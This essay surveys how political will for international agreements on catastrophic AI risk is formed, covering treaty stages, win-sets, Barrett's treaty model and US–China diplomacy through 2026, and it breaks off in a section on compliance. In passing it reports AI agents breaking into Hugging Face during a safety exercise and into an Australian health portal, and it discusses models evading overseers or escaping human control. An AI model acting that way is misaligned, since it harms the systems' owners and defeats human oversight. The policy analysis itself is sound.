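# Building political will for international agreements on catastrophic AI risk

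## What political will means and how an international agreement comes about

In an international agreement on catastrophic AI risk, states accept duties or limits concerning frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to make mass harm from those models less likely. The agreement could be as limited as a promise to warn each other of accidents, or as strict as a treaty that forbids companies to train certain models. By November 2026 governments had made several of the more limited kind of agreement. The United States and China, the two states furthest ahead in AI, had accepted no limit on how capable their models may be.

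### The risks, and why one state's restraint may not be enough

This mass harm could come from misuse, accident or loss of human control. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, describes small groups using AI to engineer a pathogen that overwhelms health systems, and an autonomous weapon that mistakes its target and sets off a war. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that is doing something they do not want. AI diplomacy also deals with lost jobs and poorer countries' access to the technology, which are important but are not catastrophic risks in this sense.

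People still disagree about how likely catastrophic harm from AI is. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026), a review essay on global AI governance, contrasts AI with climate change, where governments struggle to act even though scientists broadly agree on the problem. Smaller incidents have at least shown that harm from AI can cross borders. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* recounts that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and that Australia later reported an OpenAI agent inside a government health data portal. Australian rules that covered only Australian developers would not have prevented the second incident, because OpenAI is an American company.

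The effect of one country pausing alone also depends on who is ahead. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he was right, a pause by the United States alone would delay the next level of capability by roughly that long, perhaps longer if Chinese laboratories learn from American ones, while a pause by China alone would hardly delay it. Chesterman points out that companies can also move work to more permissive countries. And a government that believes the winner of the race will gain a lasting strategic advantage has a reason not to stop first.

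Restraint at home is still worthwhile. A state that forces its own companies to test and secure their models lowers the risk from those models whatever its rivals do, but it cannot lower the risk from models developed elsewhere.

### Political will and its four tests

*Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) set out to make the term usable. In short, it defines political will as committed support among enough key decision-makers for a particular solution to a particular problem. Without specifying these things, people often explain nothing when they make the usual complaint that governments fail to act on a problem like catastrophic AI risk because they lack political will.

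A government has political will for a particular measure, so it makes little sense to ask whether it has political will "on AI". At the September 2026 summit in Washington, the Trump administration agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but as the summit closed Trump told reporters that America was "not going to be putting on brakes". He had the will for incident reporting but not for slowing down. Political will in this sense also belongs to a group, so a minister's private conviction does not amount to political will unless the minister is a dictator.

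Post and colleagues break the definition into four components, which can serve as tests:

1. Enough decision-makers. Do the people who can approve, carry out and enforce the measure support it, or at least stand aside?
2. A shared view of the problem. Do they describe the same danger, and have they formally taken it up?
3. Real commitment. Would they pay something for it, or lose something by dropping it?
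4. A solution thought workable. Do they have the same measure in mind, and could it do the job?

To judge whether enough decision-makers support a measure, one has to identify the veto players, the people or bodies who can stop it by refusing. Campaigners and companies may influence them but are not veto players themselves. Autocracies also have veto players. Post and colleagues note that in most autocracies a large change still needs the agreement of several powerful actors, such as the army. The number of decision-makers needed can also change partway through. During the American health-care reform of 2009–10, the Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts, and with it the 60 votes needed to end debate.

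Evidence that officials share a view comes mostly from how they talk. Once their views have converged, they use similar terms and stop voicing rival interpretations. Similar terms alone are weak evidence, though, because two governments could use the same word and still fear quite different things. The White House said in September 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most writers on the subject use superintelligence for AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields, while the US government now uses it for AI in general.

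Commitment is the hardest of the four to observe, since nobody can see intentions directly. Post and colleagues suggest indirect signs: money and staff, a willingness to apply sanctions, public promises that would be embarrassing to break, and pressure from the voters or backers a politician depends on.

The requirement of a workable solution is meant to detect false political will. Politicians can win credit for a law that they never fund, or study a question until people forget about it. They can also agree on a problem but not on a solution. Both American parties accepted that Social Security faced a shortfall, but neither privatising accounts nor raising taxes and cutting benefits won enough support. A change of procedure sometimes helps. For years, members of Congress blocked the closure of surplus military bases because each wanted to protect the one at home. This continued until the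 late 1980s, when Congress had a commission draw up a single list of closures that it could reject only as a whole.

Post and colleagues had national policy in mind. For an international agreement, every state whose consent is necessary has to meet the tests, and views of the problem and solution have to match between states as well as within them.

In a hypothetical case, two countries, Norland and Sudland, are home to every company that trains frontier models. Diplomats propose barring these companies from releasing a new model until inspectors from both countries have checked whether it helps people make biological weapons.

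| Test | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Enough decision-makers | The president and 46 of 100 legislators are in favour; a treaty needs 51 | The leader is in favour; the security ministry, which controls access to the laboratories, is against |
| A shared view of the problem | Ministers talk about terrorists making pathogens | Ministers talk about models escaping human control |
| Real commitment | The president promised it on television, and the budget pays for 40 inspectors | The government issued a communiqué but has assigned no money or staff |
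| A solution thought workable | Foreign and domestic inspectors who can hold back a release | Companies test their own models and face no penalty |

Political will for this agreement does not exist, even though both governments favour testing AI models. Judging by the table, its supporters still need to win five votes in Norland and win over one ministry in Sudland. They also need to discuss what the tests are for, because a test of whether a model gives help with pathogens will not detect whether it evades its overseers.

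If the diplomats instead proposed an emergency telephone line, both countries would probably agree within weeks. That would be real political will, but for solving a different problem, because a telephone line would not keep dangerous models off the market.

*Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, criticises this whole approach and treats inaction as a collective action problem, in which each party would gain from joint action but none has enough reason to act alone. This seems at least partly right for AI. Some of Norland's 54 holdouts may fully share the president's fears but doubt that Sudland would keep its word, so it would be a mistake to count them as opponents. It is better to ask each decision-maker whether they would support a proposal, and whether they would support it if the other side were also bound and they could check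 that it complied.

### The life of an agreement

Even if Norland gets its five votes and Sudland's leader overrules the ministry, the agreement still has to pass through several stages, and different people can stop it at each one.

Leaders and senior ministers first decide which subjects their governments take up, and they can block a proposal by never taking it up. Governments then give their negotiators a mandate, which sets out what to seek and what they may concede. A government can withhold this mandate and stay away from the talks. In an international body that decides by consensus, a single member can also prevent talks from opening.

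Negotiation ends with adoption, which South Africa's foreign ministry (DIRCO) describes as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish the form and content of the text. If adoption requires consensus, any delegation can block the text. Under majority voting, an unwilling state cannot block it but can decline to join, which may do as much damage if that state is home to the relevant AI companies.

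Heads of government or their ministers then decide whether to sign. Signature often commits a state to less than the ceremony suggests. Where a treaty requires ratification, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signature does not yet express consent to be bound. It does oblige the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency.)

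Ratification is the domestic approval that binds a state to an agreement it has signed. Many agreements are most vulnerable at this stage, because people who took no part in the talks now get a say. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can defeat a treaty even if all 100 vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides, though it is unlikely to reject a treaty the leadership wants. Ratification may come months or years after signature. Post and colleagues stress that support for a measure changes over time, so a count of votes made at signing can be out of date by the time the legislature considers the agreement.

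Even then, the treaty binds its parties only once it enters into force. Its text sets the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications. If the text lists particular states that must ratify, each of those states has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 lists 44, and 25 years after it opened for signature it had still not entered into force.

Parties to an AI treaty will almost certainly want to amend it later because the technology changes so fast. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make treaties, a party that does not accept an amendment stays under the old terms, unless the original treaty provides otherwise.

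Many treaties allow a state to withdraw after giving notice, and the other parties can only try to dissuade it with arguments, offers or threats. Whether anyone inside the state can stop its government from withdrawing depends on its constitution.

### Binding and non-binding agreements

A binding agreement creates obligations under international law. A non-binding one is a political promise, so a state that breaks it may lose trust but breaks no law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on whether the parties meant to create legal obligations, not on the document's title. The United Nations includes declarations and memoranda of understanding among the names of binding instruments, but governments also use those names for non-binding texts. The memorandum on military crisis communications that Washington and Beijing agreed to sign in September 2026 could be either, depending on its wording.

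A non-binding text is attractive because it skips most of the stages above. No legislature has to ratify it, so there are fewer people to persuade, and leaders can announce it immediately. But they or their successors can drop it just as quickly. A binding text is harder to get and somewhat harder to abandon. It still has to be enforced, though, and Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most international institutions lack the means to constrain powerful states or companies.

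Chesterman describes international responses to AI so far as overwhelmingly non-binding. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 shows how weak such a promise can be. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both sides agreed no major military operation should start without a human being involved. Neither government has publicly explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding may still be worth having, but on the four tests there is almost no evidence of commitment.

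### AI diplomacy from Bletchley to Shenzhen

The main steps include these:

- November 2023: Governments meet at Bletchley Park in England for the AI Safety Summit, from which Chesterman dates the launch of safety institutes on several continents.
- September 2024: UN members agree on the Global Digital Compact but, in Chesterman's telling, have no appetite for an ambitious new institution.
- November 2024: Joe Biden and Xi agree that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* recalls.
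- February 2025: The Paris summit replaces "AI Safety" with "AI Action"; many who attended, Chesterman writes, found it closer to a trade show.
- September 2025: More than 200 public figures call for international "red lines", or agreed prohibitions, by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.
- By March 2026: The UN has established a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both of which Wilkinson and colleagues consider too weak to override states.
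- May 2026: Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, China's foreign ministry tells reporters in TAG24's account.
- 21 September 2026: Twenty-two leaders, none from the US, China, Britain or France, call for control of frontier AI, per Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: The US opposes a global regulator at the UN Security Council, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
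- 24–26 September 2026: Trump and Xi, meeting in Washington, agree on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue due in November, CBS News reports.
- By 11 November 2026: Bessent says that the dialogue now exists, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).
- 19 November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen, where, as Bessent tells it in The Straits Times, they agree to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

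## Working out who must agree and what they would accept

An agreement stricter than the Shenzhen understanding would need terms that both leaders would sign and that nobody in either country would use their power to block. Robert Putnam, an American political scientist, called this kind of problem a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Supporters of an AI agreement can use his model to work out, before talks open, which terms are possible and whose mind would have to change.

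### Two-level games and win-sets

In Putnam's account, negotiators bargain with each other at the first level and, at the second, with the legislators, ministries and interest groups at home whose support the deal needs. They do both at the same time, and a concession that pleases the foreign side may lose votes at home. Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision a deal depends on, such as a vote in parliament or a ministry's willingness to carry the deal out. A country's win-set is the range of agreements that would win ratification at home, and a deal is possible only where the win-sets overlap.

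Suppose two states are negotiating limits on AI training, on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a ban on training any new frontier model). State A's legislature would approve anything from 0 to 4. State B would accept anything from 3 to 8, because its leaders think a treaty weaker than 3 would only give people false reassurance.

| Situation | A accepts | B accepts | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|
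| At the start | 0 to 4 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 4 |
| A's limit moves to 6 | 0 to 6 | 3 to 8 | 3 to 6 |
| A's limit drops to 3 | 0 to 3 | 3 to 8 | 3 only |
| A's limit drops to 2 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 8 | None |

If an accident frightens A's legislators into raising their limit to 6, a deal becomes more likely and could be much stricter. But A's negotiator can no longer truthfully say that her legislature would reject anything above 4. B knows it would pass a 6 and can hold out for that.

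This is why a narrow win-set can help a bargainer. Putnam took the point from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in 1960 that constraints at home can help a negotiator extract concessions. If A's legislators refuse to go above 3, B has to take 3 or leave with nothing. But if they refuse to go above 2, there is no deal, even if both negotiators badly want one. Every government also has a reason to exaggerate its domestic constraints, so B may mistake a real limit for a bluff and push until the talks collapse.

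Win-sets can also widen in an unhelpful direction. If B became willing to accept a 1, the possible deals would range from 1 to 4, but every added deal would be weaker than the existing ones. Someone who believes only a 5 would make much difference to the risk gains nothing from this and should work on A's legislators instead.

Putnam thought the size of a win-set depends on what people at home want, on the rules for ratification, and on what the negotiators do, including any side payments they offer. What people want depends partly on how much they would lose if the talks failed. His main example was the Bonn economic summit of 1978, where the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to world levels while West Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. In each government, a faction already favoured the policy that foreigners were asking for, and the deal gave that faction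 enough influence to win. Foreign pressure would probably have achieved little without those factions.

A single scale leaves a lot out. A and B might both accept a 4 and still fail to reach a deal, because A would accept it only if inspectors could visit B's laboratories, and B only if they couldn't.

### Planning backwards from ratification

Since failure at ratification can undo all the work before it, it makes sense to start planning from the ratification vote. This means working out who will vote, how many of them are needed, and what they have already said they will refuse. The answers limit what is worth putting in the text, and therefore what mandate to ask for. Two American failures show how much of this can be known in advance.

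In 1995 the parties to the UN climate convention agreed in Berlin that their next round of talks would add no commitments for developing countries. In July 1997 the US Senate passed the Byrd–Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. Senators declared that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or one that required new emissions cuts from rich countries unless developing countries took on scheduled commitments in the same period. Five months later, in Kyoto, American negotiators accepted an emissions target of 7% below 1990 levels under a protocol that set no targets for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

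The Senate had published its conditions for a climate treaty, so the American negotiators knew their country's win-set and could see that the Berlin terms fell outside it. They could have pressed for modest, dated commitments from large developing countries, or told the other delegations plainly that the United States would probably stay out, so that those delegations could design the protocol accordingly. The resolution wasn't binding, and some who voted for it, such as John Kerry, supported a climate treaty in principle, so the 95 to 0 vote overstates the Senate's hostility. But 34 committed opponents would have been enough to block ratification.

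The warning signs before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were less explicit. Clinton signed it in September 1996, and the Senate rejected it in October 1999. It needed 67 votes and got 48, with 51 against. Only four Republicans voted for it.

The Senate had passed no resolution warning of this result, but anyone could have foreseen it by counting votes. Republicans had controlled the Senate since January 1995, well before negotiators finished the text, and by 1999 the treaty needed at least 22 of their votes even if every Democrat supported it. Jesse Helms, who chaired the committee that handles treaties, openly opposed it. The main objections were also well known. Opponents argued that other countries might hide small tests and that American warheads might become unreliable without testing. The administration had tried to answer the second objection with a programme for maintaining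 warheads without explosions.

A Republican Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, so the party's majority alone did not doom the test ban. Nobody in 1996, including the negotiators, could have predicted the bitterness that followed Clinton's impeachment, or that Senate leaders would hold the vote less than two weeks after scheduling it. Still, Democrats had spent two years demanding action on the treaty without securing the Republican votes they needed. When they realised they would lose, they tried to postpone the vote but failed.

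### Who could stop an AI agreement

The veto players for AI depend on what the agreement would do. For a limit on training frontier models, the list is short:

- The US president, who controls the negotiations and can simply refuse to open them.
- A blocking third of the US Senate, if the agreement takes the form of a treaty, and Congress as a whole if it requires new domestic law.
- China's top leadership, and in practice perhaps its security services, which would have to tolerate any inspection.
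- The permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France), but only if the agreement relies on the Council for enforcement.
- The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, if the agreement works by controlling the supply of advanced chips, since their companies make much of the equipment and many of the components.

Russia's position matters mainly for the fourth case. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue must rest on consensus (尚 and 谭, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). A consensus rule would give Russia a veto in the talks as well.

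### What the US administration wants

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, set out the American case at a summit in New Delhi in February, arguing that rules for AI should be local because they have to suit the needs of particular people (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). In September he told the UN Security Council that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other countries should do the same, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. If a national law turns out badly, voters can replace the people who passed it, which they can't do with an international regulator.

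Kratsios also warned in New Delhi that centralising control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. This warning deserves serious attention even from people who fear AI, because a body that could decide who may train the most powerful models would be extremely powerful, and a government that captured it might be hard to dislodge.

He also argues that governments should build expertise at home and share what they learn before they write rules, because rules written today could lock in today's mistakes. The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* quotes him as telling the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He says fear led people to give up the benefits of nuclear power for decades, and he thinks too much attention to speculative risks would protect established companies and shut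 out poorer countries.

China is another consideration for the United States. Trump told the General Assembly that whoever wins in superintelligence "wins", MeriTalk reports. He has also repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in that race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

Some of these arguments count more against a treaty than others. A treaty that the Senate approved and Congress put into law would answer most of the complaint about accountability. Joint testing of models would help if governments understand too little. The argument about the race with China is harder to answer, because a president who accepts it would want equal limits on China and proof that it was complying.

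The administration also opposes more in its speeches than in practice. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. Yet in New Delhi the United States had joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing the summit's declaration, after refusing to join the Paris statement a year earlier. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* calls this endorsement noteworthy. Four days before the APEC speech, the administration also signed a declaration with nine partner countries on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, ANI reports. Together with the incident channel agreed with China, these declarations suggest that the administration's win-set includes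 voluntary declarations, bilateral channels and technology pacts with friendly countries, but not yet any limit on training.

### What the Chinese government wants

Chinese officials argue that AI belongs to everyone, so every country should have a say in its rules. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He accused certain major powers of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He added that excluding countries from a club splits technical standards and leaves systems incompatible, which itself endangers security. etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), a Hong Kong report of the same speech, adds that he urged caution with military AI and insisted that humans keep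 the final decision.

The strongest argument for a UN framework is that AI can harm people in countries that have no AI industry, so a few producers have no right to set the rules alone. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within such a framework. The UN also suits China strategically, because China can veto any enforcement by the Security Council, and developing countries, which it courts, are a majority in the General Assembly.

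Beijing does not object to regulation as such, either. The Indian Express notes that China already has rules on algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. On 14 September it also released a third version of its AI safety framework, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

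China's distrust of limits on development is easy to understand. Fu asked for development and security to carry equal weight. When some Western AI executives called on Washington to restrict sales of powerful chips to China, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "threat" narratives and malicious competition make it harder for countries to govern AI together. The Vietnamese newspaper article *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*, in Tiền Phong, reports that one of these executives was Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, who was also asking the industry to slow down for safety. To Beijing, the two requests together can easily look like a plan to stop the race while China is behind. Even a training limit that applied equally to both countries would preserve whatever lead the Americans had when it began.

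Inspection also raises a fear of spying. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that China cannot accept giving outsiders access to confidential model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes. That is their reading rather than an official statement, but it fits what the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, wrote in a Chinese magazine in September. According to Tiền Phong's summary, Chen named American models as new threats to cybersecurity and warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI for large-scale spying and for attacks on Chinese infrastructure. A minister who believes this will see a foreign inspector as a possible spy, and he may sometimes be right, since an inspector with access to a model's weights could steal the model by copying them.

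At a meeting in Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The two win-sets therefore seem to overlap only on the least strict agreements. Hürriyet Daily News lists attacks on infrastructure and help with building bioweapons among the risks that concern both governments. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed to the Security Council that states begin with narrow agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Both governments could probably accept such a ban,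 partly because they have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. The ban would be more demanding if it required companies to prove that their models cannot help develop these weapons.

### What middle powers and poorer states want

Middle powers (states with diplomatic or economic weight that do not lead in frontier AI) want protection from the leading companies' models but also want to keep using them. According to 尚 and 谭, France's foreign minister told the Security Council that AI's capabilities should advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, and he wants common rules under the UN. The British foreign secretary asked for safe models, transparent companies and better preparation for accidents. Britain plans to put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

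Wilkinson and colleagues argue, however, that middle powers have become less keen on strict governance because they worry about losing access to frontier technology, and that Britain has put American investment ahead of the AI regulation it promised. Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea were among the nine partners that signed the November declaration with Washington. So a middle power's speech in favour of global rules is weak evidence of what it would do if the United States made access to chips or models conditional on staying out of them.

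According to Wilkinson and colleagues, most poorer states have no frontier AI of their own and depend on technology from the United States or China, so many care more about getting computing power and data than about writing rules. Both powers are already seeking their support. In New Delhi, Kratsios announced loans and other finance for countries that import American AI, plus a new branch of the Peace Corps that will send technical volunteers. At a June summit in Washington, a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged countries not to rebuild the whole supply chain at home, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Fu offers open-source technology and a place in China's own governance initiative.

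A limit on frontier training could start without most of these countries, but it would need more of them later, when companies looked for somewhere else to train. UN-led rules would need their votes from the beginning. Cheap access to safe models would be the obvious thing to offer them in return.

### The barriers, and what later events did to them

Wilkinson and colleagues concluded in March 2026 that the politics and economics of AI made coordination nearly impossible. The United States and China put national advantage first. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China won't open its laboratories. Private investment far exceeds what states can spend, and international institutions lack the technical skill to keep up. They also wrote that AI was still a peripheral concern for most decision-makers, but they expected that to change within two years.

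In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay from around 2025, Leicht is more pessimistic about treaties made in advance. He thinks the large AI powers lack a reason to agree, and that many proposals mistake this for a problem that clever design can solve. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 halted an arms race only once Britain could no longer afford it and America had little need for more ships. In his view, the United States needs almost nothing from anyone else on AI rules. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible but have not made it acceptable to suspicious governments. Middle powers know and care less about AI than the countries they hope to restrain, and any push from them may look like an attempt to catch up.

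Leicht also notes that governments disagree about how important AI is. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips, India and the European Union barely bargained over their places, which he takes as evidence that their diplomats had not grasped what was at stake. Governments also keep changing their minds. Officials drafted the EU's AI Act as a technical law on consumer products, and it almost failed when AI became a major political subject and more senior politicians reopened what the officials had settled. He expects the same to happen to any treaty that takes years to negotiate.

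By late 2026, many governments were paying attention to AI. It came up in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly in September, while only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems. But governments still don't share a view of the danger. Nine days before that meeting, Trump called warnings that AI threatens humanity a hoax, according to Tiền Phong.

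The standstill between Washington and Beijing that Wilkinson and colleagues described also eased a little, since the two governments now have a dialogue and a channel for incidents. Leicht could fairly count this in his favour, because he predicted that governments would make narrow deals in reaction to events, and this deal followed a summer of incidents involving AI agents. But the deal does count against reading either work to mean that the two powers cannot agree on anything.

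Middle powers look slightly less helpless than Leicht suggested. France used its presidency of the Security Council to bring frontier AI risk before all five permanent members. The Council discussed it, and the two leading powers then restated their opposing positions.

Verification remains as hard as it was. The two powers have announced no inspections, and Chen's article and the November declaration suggest that both are guarding their technology more closely. America has little more incentive to accept international rules than before. The breach of Australia's health portal gave Australia a reason to want such rules, but Washington could deal with OpenAI under its own laws. A serious attack on the United States using a Chinese model would put more pressure on the administration, because no American law could prevent another.

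Leicht worries about governments changing their minds, but the United States has so far not made the change that supporters of a training limit would welcome. Kratsios totally rejected global governance of AI in February, and Trump was still saying much the same in November, after the agent attacks, the Security Council meeting and two summits with Xi. Supporters should not assume that the next incident alone will change the American position.

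## Choosing a goal that is worth reaching and can be reached

The US and Chinese governments currently seem to agree only on the least strict measures, so supporters of an AI agreement have to decide how much to ask for. They could propose something both governments would accept this year, which might change very little, or something that would greatly lower the risk but that neither would sign today. Researchers who study treaties call this a trade-off between depth and participation. Depth is how much an agreement changes what states would otherwise do, and participation is how many of the states that matter to the problem join.

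### Depth against participation

No world government can force a state to join a treaty, so an agreement lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside. The economist Scott Barrett worked out the consequences in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), using a simple model in which each country decides whether to act on a shared problem such as pollution. Acting costs a country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b. If z countries act, each of them gains bz − c, and each of the others gains bz.

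Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each can act at a cost of 3.5 to itself and a benefit of 1 to every country, including itself. A country that acts alone loses 2.5, so it won't act alone. If all ten act, each gets a benefit of 10 at a cost of 3.5, for a net gain of 6.5 each and 65 in total.

Barrett assumes that the members of a treaty decide together whether to act, and that they act only if this leaves them better off than if they all stopped. Three members would each get 3 and pay 3.5, so they would stop. Four members would each get 4 and pay 3.5, which leaves a gain of 0.5. The treaty therefore needs at least four members, and in the model it gets exactly four:

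- A member stays because, if it left, the other three would stop acting. It would then get 0 instead of 0.5.
- An outsider doesn't join because it already gets 4 for free. If it joined, five countries would act, and it would get 5 minus 3.5, or 1.5.

The four members gain 2 between them and the six outsiders gain 24, for a total of 26 out of a possible 65. Each outsider gains eight times as much as each member, and every country would rather be an outsider.

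More generally, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit. With the benefit still at 1, different costs give these results:

| Cost of acting | Countries that join | Total gain with the treaty | Total gain if all ten act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett concludes that self-enforcing treaties achieve the least when countries need them most. In an example with ten countries, all ten join only when acting is so expensive that they have hardly anything to gain. When acting is cheap, the remaining members keep acting after one leaves, so leaving goes unpunished.

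The ten countries could also agree to do less each. If every country does four tenths of the full action, each gives up 1.4 and gets 4, a gain of 2.6. The total gain is 26, the same as with four full members but shared equally. Barrett (2002), in *Consensus Treaties*, argues that countries will often do better with a treaty that is "broad but shallow", though he has to loosen his assumptions about rationality to reach that conclusion. This is because a country that left the shallow treaty would gain 3.6 instead of 2.6 as long as the other nine continued, and they would want to continue because they would still gain 2.2 each. The treaty therefore holds only if everyone believes that one departure would end it.

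Another option is to penalize countries that stay out. An outsider gains 2.5 by not joining the four members, and this gain stays the same as more countries join. A penalty above 2.5 therefore makes joining the better choice for every outsider, and once all ten countries have joined, none is penalized. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer used trade sanctions for this purpose, while Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol had nothing similar. The threat has to be believable, though, and trade sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

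Real treaties vary in more ways than the model allows. In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) compared more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer countries ratified treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement made no significant difference. More countries joined treaties that offered financial or technical assistance, and treaties that had procedures for settling disputes. They conclude that negotiators don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to get more countries to join.

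This is encouraging, but it may not carry over to AI. Bernauer and colleagues could study only treaties that governments had finished negotiating, and they accept that some of the hardest problems may never lead to a finished treaty. A government may also object much less to inspectors in a nature reserve than to inspectors in a laboratory it considers vital to its security.

States don't all have to promise the same thing. Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) uses a bargaining model to show that, for many problems, states don't have to choose between more members and deeper commitments if each can set its policies at a different level. NYU CIC's *What Makes International Agreements Work* says it is common for some states to accept deep obligations and others shallow ones. An AI treaty could place heavy duties on the few states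 that have frontier companies and ask the rest only to refuse to host forbidden training.

### Where AI departs from the model

In Barrett's model, every country that acts adds the same benefit. This fits some AI risks quite well. If ten countries make their companies protect their AI models against theft, each country reduces the danger a little.

Agreement should be easier because few states can build frontier AI. With only two countries, the model always allows full cooperation, because neither can rely on the other to keep cooperating alone. A limit on frontier training would at first need the United States and China, and perhaps the countries that supply their chips.

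But one defector may be enough to cause disaster. Barrett elsewhere calls this a "weakest link" problem. The usual example is polio, which nobody can eradicate while it still circulates in one country. If a single company builds a superintelligence that escapes human control, the other companies' caution will hardly matter.

Suppose instead that each of the ten countries loses 3.5 by refraining from building superintelligence, and each gets 10 only if all of them refrain. A treaty among four countries would now achieve nothing, and neither would ten countries that each refrained four tenths of the time. But no country would gain from free-riding, because one that broke away would get 0 instead of 6.5, while the other nine would lose 3.5 each. Every government would want to refrain only if it felt sure that the others would too, so supporters of a treaty would need good inspections more than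 penalties.

All this assumes that governments expect a breakaway to be a disaster for themselves too. A leader might instead think that his country could control a superintelligence and would gain 8 by having it first. He would prefer 8 to 6.5, so he would cheat unless the others could catch him early enough to stop him. Trump's remark that whoever wins in superintelligence "wins" is close to this view. What leaders believe about the danger largely determines whether the two powers face a problem of trust or a race that each wants to win.

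The weakest-link picture is also too stark in one respect, because even a partial agreement can delay superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025. In the accompanying paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess that if America paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably add a couple of years. Safety researchers could do a lot in two years, and so could diplomats trying to bring in the next few countries, though the delay alone would not be a solution.

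### Treaties that are easy to keep

Supporters who want a lasting treaty may favor one that states can easily obey. In the 1990s, a group of scholars observed that states comply with most treaties even though hardly anyone enforces them. They blamed violations mainly on vague texts, weak administrations and unexpected events, and recommended advice and assistance instead of punishment.

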